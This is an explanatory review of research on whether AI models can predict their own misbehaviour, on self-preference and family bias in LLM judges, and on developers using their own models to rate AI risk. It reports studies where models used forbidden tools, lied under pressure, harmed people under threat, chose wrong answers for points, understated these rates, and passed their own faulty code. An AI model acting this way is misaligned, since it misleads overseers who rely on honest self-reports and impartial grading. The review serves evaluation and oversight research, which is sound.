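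### Predicting failure and misbehaviour

A model can also rate its own actions before taking them, or estimate whether it has succeeded before anyone checks. On ordinary tasks, models are too confident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chances of success, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. Agents can still be overconfident after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini's estimate of its success rate at that point was 77%, when the true rate was 22%.

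Most of the models in the study by Barkan and colleagues could still predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. A model could make such predictions based on how hard the tasks are in general, without any information about its own abilities. To tell whether it is using such information, researchers also have to ask it to predict which tasks someone else would complete.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models showed nine behaviours, most of them undesirable, and asked the models to predict this. They tested nine models, three of them at two reasoning settings. To measure how easily a model gives in to users, for example, they had it answer questions in various school and university subjects, then had the user insist on a wrong answer. The model's rate for each subject was the share of its correct answers that it abandoned. Separately,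 they described the situation to the model and asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. They then asked the same about "capable AI agents in general".

The table compares these predictions with the measured rates. Correlation shows whether a method identified the conditions in which a model behaved worse. An error of 1 means 100 percentage points.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation | Average error | Signed error |
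|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the test items | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the test items | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the test items | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
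| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

When models were asked about themselves from a description, their predictions were off by 25 points on average, and nearly all of the error came from underestimating the true rate. The average error of 0.25 and signed error of −0.19 imply that underestimates contributed 22 points and overestimates 3. When the models were asked about AI agents in general, underestimates contributed 17 points and overestimates 10, so those predictions were slightly less accurate on average but much less one-sided.

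The test items improved the predictions, but questions about the model itself helped no more than questions about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves even predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Given another model's measured results, Claude Sonnet 4 also forecast that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same results, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19.

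### Where the answers flatter the model

Six of the tests measured clear misbehaviour. The signed errors below come from the questions that gave only a description.

| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Serious harm to people or an employer when under threat | −0.33 | −0.17 |
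| Breaking a company's policy for an insistent customer | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | −0.02 | +0.31 |

In all six, the model predicted less misbehaviour for itself than for AI agents in general, by 15 points on average. The understatement was largest for the most serious conduct. Models predicted higher accuracy on knowledge questions for themselves than for other agents, so they weren't simply giving low numbers to every question about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison of these shifts after seeing the test results, which makes it less secure than the claims they had fixed in advance, such as the confirmed prediction that models would understate their rates overall.

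A model's prediction about itself can be flattering and still accurate. When models predicted how often they would choose a wrong answer that earns more points, they were almost exactly right on average, while their predictions for other agents were far too high. But this accuracy depended on the wording. When a fuller description made clear that the model would be giving a wrong answer for points, Gemini's average prediction for itself fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek's fell from 44% to 8%. When shown the actual test items, the models understated their rate by 21 percentage points.

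The forbidden-tool test shows most clearly why a model's denial carries so little information. Every model said it would never use the tool. GPT-5.5 was correct, since it never did in any of the ten scored conditions, but the other models used it in about 42% of cases on average. Blandfort and Pawar left GPT-5.5 out of the averages for this test because a model that never misbehaves gives no variation to predict. They made nine such omissions across all the tests. If the omitted models all correctly predicted zero, including them would reduce the overall understatement from 19 points to about 17.

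Some of the understatement may come from how models interpret the question. In a follow-up with six smaller models, changing only the subject from "you" to AI agents in general reduced the share of answers of exactly zero from 72% to 49%. The models' reasoning suggests that they treated "would you" as a question about what they ought to do and the general version as a request for a forecast. A person asked how often they would lie might also answer "never" as a promise, but such an answer is a poor basis for a risk rating.

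Models that deliberately concealed their behaviour would give the same low answers, so Blandfort and Pawar tried a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model saw a list of behaviours and said how many of them it would show, without saying which. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of the model's tendency to show it, which no single answer reveals. On the four tests where they tried this, the estimates did not correlate with the models' actual behaviour. This is some evidence against the models having hidden knowledge of how they behave, though a model determined to conceal its conduct could also give misleading counts.

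Blandfort and Pawar think that models mostly repeat a general picture of AI assistants, learned from text, and make it more favourable when the question is about themselves. The lenient code reviews probably have a different cause. If models were lenient because they assumed their own work was careful, telling a model that it wrote the patch should matter nearly as much as putting the patch in its own turn, and it doesn't. If the causes do differ, a fresh conversation would do little to correct a model's predictions about itself.

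### What models do know about themselves

Models may still know something about themselves. The usual test is whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own states that an outsider with the same text lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an ability that only appears to pass this test. A model can work out its temperature setting from a sentence it has just written, but another model that reads the prompt and the sentence does equally well.

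Other experiments have found that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own answers, and it did so better than a second model with the same information about the first. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own decisions helped to predict their later behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which models trained to behave in a certain way, such as taking risks, could describe that tendency. This ability would be especially useful for risk ratings if it extended to tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained.

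One claim is that models can sense changes to their own internal activity. When researchers at Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude models, the models sometimes reported that something had happened. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open-weight models and added a control, in which an unusual prompt steered the model towards a concept without anyone altering its internal activity. The models often reported tampering in the control too, so they seem to have noticed that something was odd without knowing what. This doesn't refute the original result, because the Claude model from that work wasn't available to outsiders.

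*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed.

The disagreement is partly about what the model has to predict. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model produces its answer to a single prompt in one computation, and training can teach it to report something about that computation. No single computation represents how often the model would lie across hundreds of situations. A model could therefore predict its next answer well but still be poor at predicting its rate of misbehaviour, which a risk rating depends on. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models became better at predicting it, but the training also changed that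 behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training.

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear sign that more capable models know themselves better. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation for frontier models' predictions about themselves was only 0.02 higher than for smaller models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Where frontier models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted other models' behaviour better. Kauk suggested better self-knowledge as one possible reason why expensive models give higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe. If more capable models do give higher estimates because they know more, that knowledge is more likely to be about AI systems in general than about themselves.

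## Judges that score models of their own family

A company that doesn't want a model to rate its own work can give the task to another model from the same developer, but the ratings may still be too generous. A judge with self-preference scores its own output higher than the quality warrants, and a judge with family bias does the same for output from related models. Both biases can affect ratings of unlabelled text in a new conversation, whereas self-attribution bias depends mostly on where an action appears in a conversation.

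### How much of a gap is bias

Suppose a judge gives answers from its own family an average score of 8 out of 10 and answers from other families an average of 6. The gap could come from favouritism, better answers, or both. Outside raters can score the same answers to show how much of the gap comes from quality.

| | Own family | Other families | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
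| Outside raters | 7.5 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Judge minus outside raters | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Quality accounts for 1.3 points of the 2.0-point gap. The other 0.7 is bias, because the judge scored its own family 0.5 points too high and the others 0.2 points too low. This assumes that the outside raters are right about the difference in quality. They can be more or less lenient than the judge overall, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the gap.

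The judge and the outside raters do have to spread their scores equally widely. If the judge stretched every one-point difference in quality to 1.54 points, the 1.3-point difference would become 2.0 points without any bias. The four averages can't distinguish a wider spread from bias, but individual scores would show whether the judge still favours its own family among answers that the outside raters scored equally.

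Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, make this comparison with a regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once. In simplified form, it is:

$$\text{judge's score} = a_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{same family}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the description inside it fits and 0 if it doesn't. For judge *j*, *a* measures general leniency, β measures how widely the judge spreads its scores, γ measures self-preference, and λ measures family bias. The second bracket is 0 for the judge's own answers, so the two biases are measured separately.

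In one study, nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. Three trained people and all nine models then scored the 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models, especially on how faithful they were to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, but the Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

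These effects were small, roughly 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and a difference of 0.02 was enough to change which of two leading models ranked higher.

Noise in the human scores can make the bias look larger than it is. All three people agreed on 81% of the ratings, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28. A regression that uses a noisy measure of quality underestimates how strongly the judge responds to quality, so it counts some of the real difference in quality as bias. In the example above, if noise reduced the estimate of β from 1 to 0.7, the regression would attribute only 0.91 points of the gap to quality and 1.09 to bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from a model family left out of the comparison, which is reassuring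 but doesn't rule out errors that all the models share.

### Other models as outside raters

Because human scores are expensive, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, relied mainly on verdicts from three models that weren't being tested (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). They call the combined verdicts the gold judgments. For each of 500 prompts, a judge read its own answer and a rival's, in both orders, and picked the better one. Its self-preference was the share of comparisons in which it picked its own answer, minus the share its answers won under the gold judgments.

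When Qwen2.5-72B competed with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen's answers won 54.5% of comparisons by the gold judgments, 52.3% with Qwen as the judge and 50.0% with Llama as the judge. Subtracting the gold figure shows that Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Without that subtraction, the two judges' figures would suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself.

Chen and colleagues also report that small models favour themselves much more than large ones do. Against the same Llama model, the smallest Qwen2.5 model overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version overrated its own by 2.1. They suggest that larger models are better at judging quality, which could explain nearly the whole result without any favouritism. If the smallest model's answers deserved to win 5% of comparisons, a judge that chose at random would give them 50%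 and appear to favour itself by 45 points.

Random choices pull every win rate towards 50%, so results that move away from 50% are better evidence of bias. A reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen won 49.0% of its comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B according to the gold judgments, but 53.8% according to its own verdicts. Guessing can't produce that change, but it can explain the Llama result above, in which the judge's verdicts raised its own win rate from 45.5% to exactly 50%.

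The gold judgments are only moderately reliable. On 100 comparisons, they matched human annotators 74% of the time. Given how often each side chose the stronger model, they would have matched about 54% of the time by chance, so the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.43.

### Errors that a program can confirm

A program can check some questions about an answer without human or model raters. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two benchmarks that can be checked this way. In IFEval, each prompt gives instructions such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, hidden tests show whether code works. Twelve models answered the prompts and then judged each answer against one criterion at a time.

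The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers by models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the results on LiveCodeBench for the largest model of each family and for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model.

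| Judge | Own failures passed (%) | Other families' failures passed (%) | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 20.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8 | 57.9 | 1.3 | 19.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3 | 50.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.8 | −1.3 |

The paper reports the ratios, and the last column shows how much they depend on the judge's general accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B has a far higher ratio than Llama 4 Maverick, but self-preference caused Llama to pass more additional failures. A judge that makes very few mistakes on other models' code can have a high ratio even if it makes only a modest number on its own. The difference is more useful than the ratio to a company that relies on the judge to catch faults.

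GPT-5 comes out worst on either measure. It wrote the best code of the 12, so its remaining mistakes were probably subtle, and any judge might have missed them. Pombal and colleagues tested this explanation by grouping the code according to how often all 12 judges misjudged it. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. In the fourth, which was the easiest to judge, it missed none of its own failures. They also compared GPT-5's judgments on tests that both its own code and a strong rival's code had failed. GPT-5 passed its own code 5 to 12 times as often as the rival's, depending on the rival. Subtle mistakes therefore explain only part of the ratio of 20.

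The judges also tended to favor other models from their own family. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass a failure in GPT-OSS-120B's code as in code from other families. The two Claude models were 1.6 and 1.7 times as likely to pass failures from their own family, while one Gemma model was slightly less likely to. On IFEval, the self-preference ratios were much closer to 1, and only two of the 12 were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it is based on seven mistakes in 32 failed instructions.

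The results for GPT-5 and those of Khullar and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the work by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-5 sorted its own working and faulty patches almost perfectly in a fresh conversation. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it stays the same if a judge rates all its own code two points too high. On LiveCodeBench, the judge must answer yes or no, so extra leniency makes some right answers wrong. The tasks also differ, because whether code passes one hidden test is a narrower question than whether a whole patch works.

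### One answer, several judges

There is no program to confirm most risk ratings, but the judges on a panel can act as outside raters for one another. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to compare answers from the same families to 194 prompts. Each judge compared every pair of families in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts. No judge rated its own answers, so any favouritism was towards other models in its family. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders, 0 if it lost in both and 0.5 if the winner changed with the order.

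Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families can overstate its bias, because other judges may also score that family's answers highly. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460, a gap of 0.160. But the other three judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544, so only 0.076 of the gap depends on the judge and the answer being from the same family. This is the same calculation as for the gap of 2.0, with the other judges in place of the outside raters.

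| Family | Gap in its own judge's scores | Part due to quality | Part due to family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.160 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.058 | −0.026 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Yi | −0.004 | −0.080 | 0.076 |

Without the correction for answer quality, Qwen's judge looks heavily biased and Yi's looks impartial, although each favoured its own family by the same amount. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four, which hid its judge's bias.

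The average family bias was 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points. It hardly changed when Awuni and colleagues ran smaller judges at higher numerical precision. Accounting for the human verdict in 248 comparisons did not reduce it either. But its size depends heavily on which models are included, and without Qwen's judge the average fell to 0.037.

The result for Yi is the least secure because its judge may have been guessing, as the small Qwen models may have been. Yi's judge gave its own family 0.497, and a judge that guessed would give every family 0.5. Its verdicts changed with the order of the answers in 53.4% of pairs, which is also close to what guessing would produce. Guessing can't explain the bias in the other three families, because their judges scored their own family above 0.5 and higher than the other judges did.

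The order of the answers affected every judge's verdicts. Gemma's judge changed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs when the order was swapped, mostly because it picked whichever answer came first. Pairs with changed verdicts count as 0.5 for each side, so the total doesn't reflect any family bias in them. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the researchers found a bias of 0.211. They don't treat this as a better estimate, because some judges contributed many more consistent pairs than others.

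*The Judge Is Not Impartial* applies the same principle to medicine, with newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took 620 questions that American doctors had asked during their work. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the bias is:

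$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the rank bias is +1. The average bias was +1.22 positions, and all eight models favoured their own answers, including the models whose answers were among the weakest. Part of this average is a side effect of ranking, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down. If all eight models moved their own answers up equally, each did so by about 1.07 positions, and the other 0.15 came from the other judges moving that answer down to make room for their own.

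The models also conducted 200 simulated consultations with a patient played by another model. The rank bias in these consultations was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, and didn't clearly change with the length of the conversation. Ansari and colleagues measured self-preference, not family bias, but the seven outside judges for each model included one from its own family. If models also favour others in their family, the true self-preference is somewhat larger than the reported figure.

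### Why the results differ

Both Claude models favoured their own answers in the medical rankings, but Pombal and colleagues found no such bias in the Claude models they tested on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with thousands of yes-or-no criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 0.90, meaning it was slightly stricter with itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.93, too close to 1 to count as a difference. Llama 4 Maverick was much stricter with itself, at 0.71, while GPT-5 was more lenient, at 1.54. Compared with how they scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself more than four extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11.

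One possible reason is that the reference ratings hid a bias. No program can check most HealthBench criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large judges, one from each family, as the reference. Each judge's own family therefore had a vote on what counted as correct. Removing that vote raised GPT-OSS-120B's ratio from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The ratios for Claude Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick stayed almost unchanged, so the vote doesn't explain why those two showed no bias.

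The format of the task is a more likely reason. Judges in the medical rankings saw all eight answers together, while those on HealthBench judged one answer against one criterion. Pombal and colleagues compared formats on IFEval and found much more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they checked criteria. The researchers suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it sees the answers together. But the Claude models in the rankings were also newer, and no study has run the same models on the same medical answers in both formats.

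The bias also depends on the subject. In the same study, with the same format, Llama 4 Maverick was more lenient towards itself on code and stricter with itself on medical conversations. A bias measured on one task therefore can't be used to correct the same judge's scores on another.

### Preference for a name

Most of these tests gave the judges only the text, but models can also favour a name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports that models favoured their own names, companies and chief executives in word-association tasks. This preference disappeared when the researchers queried the models through the programming interface for developers, where the models often could not identify themselves.

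To test why models favour their own developer, the researchers told a model either its true identity or that it was a competitor's model. The model favoured whichever developer it was told had made it. If training had taught it to favour its actual developer, that preference should have persisted under the false identity. What a model is told about its identity in the current conversation therefore seems to matter more in these tasks than who made it.

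A company can use the same method on a risk rating by keeping the incident report the same and changing only the line in the instructions that tells the rater which model it is. If a Claude model rated a failure by an OpenAI product as less severe when told it was ChatGPT, the assigned identity would be influencing the score. This test separates that influence from the developer's general reputation, which stays the same in both versions. The check proposed for the incident tracker, which changes the developer's name in the report, would need other raters to separate the two.

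Hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem. In the medical study, the judges showed the rank bias of 1.22 positions without knowing which model had written each answer. Ansari and colleagues then labelled every answer to 200 of the questions with the model that had written it, and the bias fell by 0.094 positions, or about 8% of the main figure.

That is surprising if models favour their own name. The judges may not have known their own names, as with the models reached through the programming interface, so a label such as "Claude Opus 5" wouldn't have told Claude Opus 5 that the answer was its own. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, all ten models favoured the label "your own selection", which a model can understand without knowing its name. Visible names may also have made the judges rely more on each model's reputation and less on the text. Repeating the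 medical rankings with judges that have been told which model they are would help to separate the two explanations.

### Familiar text, recognition and shared standards

Some evidence supports each of three explanations for the text-based bias. The first is that judges prefer familiar text. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the tokens in each answer. The typical probability per token was about 50% for answers from the judge's own family and about 25% for other answers. When they added this measure to their regression, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%.

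The researchers treat the 61% figure as a description only, so it doesn't show that familiarity causes that much of the bias. The judge may also consider familiar text good for other reasons. Pombal and colleagues found less support for familiarity as an explanation. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge, judges still passed their own failed code 1.48 times as often as other models'. On the other two collections, the ratio in this group was close to 1.

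In a stronger test, Chen and colleagues changed the text itself by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each comparison in the same new style. When that style was "attractive", Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. When it was humorous, Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. The wording of an answer evidently contributes to the bias. But rewriting makes an answer both less familiar and harder to recognise, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes reduced the bias.

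The second explanation is that the judge recognises its own work. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. When a judge correctly claimed its own code, it was 1.88 times as likely to pass a failure in it as in other families' code. When it didn't recognise its code, it was only 0.72 times as likely. The contrast was weaker on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and on IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). It is also possible that judges claim code because they already think it is good. Recognition is a less natural explanation for bias towards other models in the same family, unless judges mistake those models' writing for their own.

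The third explanation is shared standards, which involve no favouritism. A model that misunderstands a programming problem will write code based on the misunderstanding, then pass the code because it looks correct. A relative with similar training may misunderstand the problem in the same way. Pombal and colleagues found that models from different families also share such errors. On criteria that all 12 models' answers had failed, every "pass" was a mistake, but the five largest judges agreed with each other more than chance would predict, which means they were making some of the same mistakes.

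The rewriting experiment is one way to separate shared standards from the other two explanations. Rewriting removes most of the familiar style but should leave mistakes in the content, so any bias from shared standards should remain. Some bias did remain, although part of it could be due to guessing by the smaller judges. Repeating the experiment on code with known faults would be more informative, because a program could confirm that each fault was still there after rewriting.

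More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce self-preference. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged more accurately with extra reasoning, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. That increase is hard to interpret, since the ratio can rise just because the judge makes fewer mistakes on other models' answers. GPT-5's ratio hardly changed with the amount of reasoning. If a judge's error comes from a mistaken standard, applying that standard with more reasoning may only produce a better argument for the same verdict.

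### From quality to danger

All these effect sizes concern how good or correct an answer is. Whether they apply to danger scores depends first on who wrote the text. People write most vulnerability descriptions, threatening messages and incident reports, so only a preference for a name is likely to affect those ratings. All the mechanisms could affect ratings of code, plans or transcripts from a related model.

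A small average bias in quality scores is no evidence that a judge will catch dangerous outputs, because dangerous outputs are rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a model family's outputs deserves a danger score of 1.0, and that a judge from the same family gives each of these 0.2 but scores the other 99 correctly. The judge would miss every dangerous output, yet its average error would be only 0.008, less than half of the roughly 0.02 that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found for quality.

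The tests on failed criteria are more relevant because they measure how often a judge overlooks a known fault. Some HealthBench criteria describe something harmful or undesirable, and a judge that overlooks it makes the answer look better than it is. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference on these criteria than on those describing something desirable. The increase was larger for conversations about emergency referrals, one of the areas where judges were most lenient towards themselves and where failing to send a patient to hospital is a real danger. In these conversations, judging its own answer raised a judge's odds of being too generous about twice as much as it did in conversations without a listed topic. This estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 3.9 times, and the reference verdicts came from a majority of models instead of doctors.

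A judge that is lenient about the quality of a related model's text may not always be lenient about its danger. It might find the model's instructions for an attack clear and well organised, and therefore rate them as more dangerous. Safety training could also make a judge especially strict about text that resembles its own, much as Llama 3 8B rated the faithfulness of its own text harshly. To learn whether the bias raises or lowers danger ratings, researchers have to measure those ratings directly.

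The crossed design could do this with few changes. Models from four families would each write code, some of it with security flaws that a program can confirm. Judges from all four families would then rate the danger of every piece without being told which model wrote it. For each flawed piece, we would subtract the average of the three unrelated judges' ratings from the related judge's rating. If a company blocks anything rated 8 or higher, a one-point bias is enough to let through a flaw that the unrelated judges rate 8 and the related judge rates 7.

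## Developers that use their own models to rate their own risks

When a developer uses its own model to rate the risks of its AI, the company has an interest in the result, and the model may favor models from its own family. Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it published a figure for how much of its research Claude performs, based on ratings by Claude models. The figure is relevant to risk because AI that speeds up its own development could create dangers faster than people can find and control them.

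### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers measure how much of their AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. The first measure is the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built it by examining internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents. Its ratings use a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation.

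| Level | AI's part in the work | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From none to limited help | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything, with no human involved | None |

In February 2026, the share at AL4 was under 1%.

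Whether 26% is right depends mainly on how the rater separates AL3 from AL4. An engineer who writes a short request, checks the result twice and asks for changes could plausibly rate the task at either level. If the rater moved one in ten AL3 tasks up a level, the index would rise from 26% to about 32%. Mint's account gives no figure for agreement between Claude and human raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

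The rise since February is easier to defend than the level. Let *p* be the true share of work at AL4, *s* the share of that work the rater recognises, and *f* the share of other work that it wrongly puts there. The index then shows:

$$\text{reported share} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Because the reported share in February was under 1%, *f* must have been about 1% or less. An error rate that small would add less than one percentage point to August's 26%, so a constant tendency to overrate Claude's role can't explain the increase.

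A change in the error rate could still explain the difference between the two months' ratings. AL3 tasks are the easiest to mistake for AL4, and there may have been fewer of them in February. A newer Claude model may have done the later ratings. The records may also have changed, since agents that write more of the documentation can overstate their own part in the work. To check, Anthropic could use the same rater for both months' records and have people rate a sample from each month without knowing the dates.

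It is also unclear whether Anthropic would benefit from a figure that is too high or too low, whereas a self-interested rater would probably set most risk scores too low. A high figure makes Anthropic's product look strong, and AP reports that the company plans to sell shares to the public in November 2026. But a high figure also makes the company look closer to the danger levels in its own safety policy.

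### Who grades the tests in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model. Much of the evidence in these cards comes from automated behaviour tests. One model plays a user or simulates a workplace, the tested model responds, and a third model scores the transcript for conduct such as deception. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, Claude models have typically filled all three roles. OpenAI and Google also use language models to grade answers to large sets of safety prompts.

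OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 describes one such grader, which checked whether the claims in GPT-5's answers were true. Human raters agreed with it on 75% of claims. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims each side judged true. If both judged half of them true, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa would be 0.5. If both judged 90% true, chance would give 82%, so 75% would be worse than guessing. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That may be true, but looking only at disagreements can't reveal claims that both misjudged.

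Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro compares its automated safety scores with those of the previous model. Where the scores had worsened, people reviewed the failures and judged nearly all of them to be false alarms or not serious. This kind of review can only lower the failure count. Suppose a grader flags 100 of 1,000 answers, 60 of them wrongly, and misses another 40 that are unsafe. Reviewing the flags cuts the count from 100 to 40, but the true number is 80, so the original count was closer. A fair review would also include a sample of the answers that passed.

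Some of the most important conclusions rest on people's judgement instead. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated R&D mainly by surveying 16 staff, because its models had reached the top of its tests. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in May. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse questions. Even with perfect questions, the sample would have been too small, because up to 17% of the wider staff could still have answered yes if all 16 people had answered no.

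### Petri, Bloom and a test between rivals

Anthropic has released two of its auditing tools, so outsiders can run them with a different judge model. In Petri, released in October 2025, an auditor model probes another model in simulated conversations, and a judge model scores the transcripts. In Anthropic's first trial, on 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least risky, narrowly ahead of GPT-5. That ranking may be correct, but a judge that slightly favored related models would be enough to produce such a narrow lead. Having judges from other developers score the same transcripts would show whether the order holds.

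Bloom, from December 2025, generates many test scenarios for one chosen behaviour and scores how strongly each transcript shows it. Anthropic's staff scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.92, and picking the best of 11 judges inflates the 0.86 somewhat. More importantly, a judge could correlate highly with human scores and still score every Claude transcript two points too low, which would make Claude look safer than its rivals.

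In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to run and score the conversations in its tests. It found OpenAI's o3 at least as well behaved as its own models. It also found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with harmful requests. The o3 finding is more persuasive because Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent a favourable result for a rival.

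The exercise can't show how much the choice of grader affected the results, because each company used its own tests. To find out, both companies' graders would have to score the same transcripts from both companies' models. If Claude gave Claude's transcripts a 3 for misconduct and GPT's a 5, while the OpenAI grader gave both a 4, Claude would have found a two-point gap between the models and the OpenAI grader would have found none. Human scores could then show which grader was off.

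### Two conflicts of interest

A developer that uses its own model to rate its own risks has two conflicts of interest, and removing one does not remove the other. First, it chooses the rater, the question, the pass mark and which results to publish. Second, it trained the rater, so the model may have picked up the company's view of what counts as safe, or may share blind spots with the model it is rating.

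The first conflict can distort a score even if everyone is honest. Suppose a company tries five graders with equal overall accuracy, but their average danger scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If it keeps the one with the lowest average because that grader seems to raise the fewest false alarms, its published scores will be about 0.6 points too low. Committing to a grader before seeing any results would prevent this.

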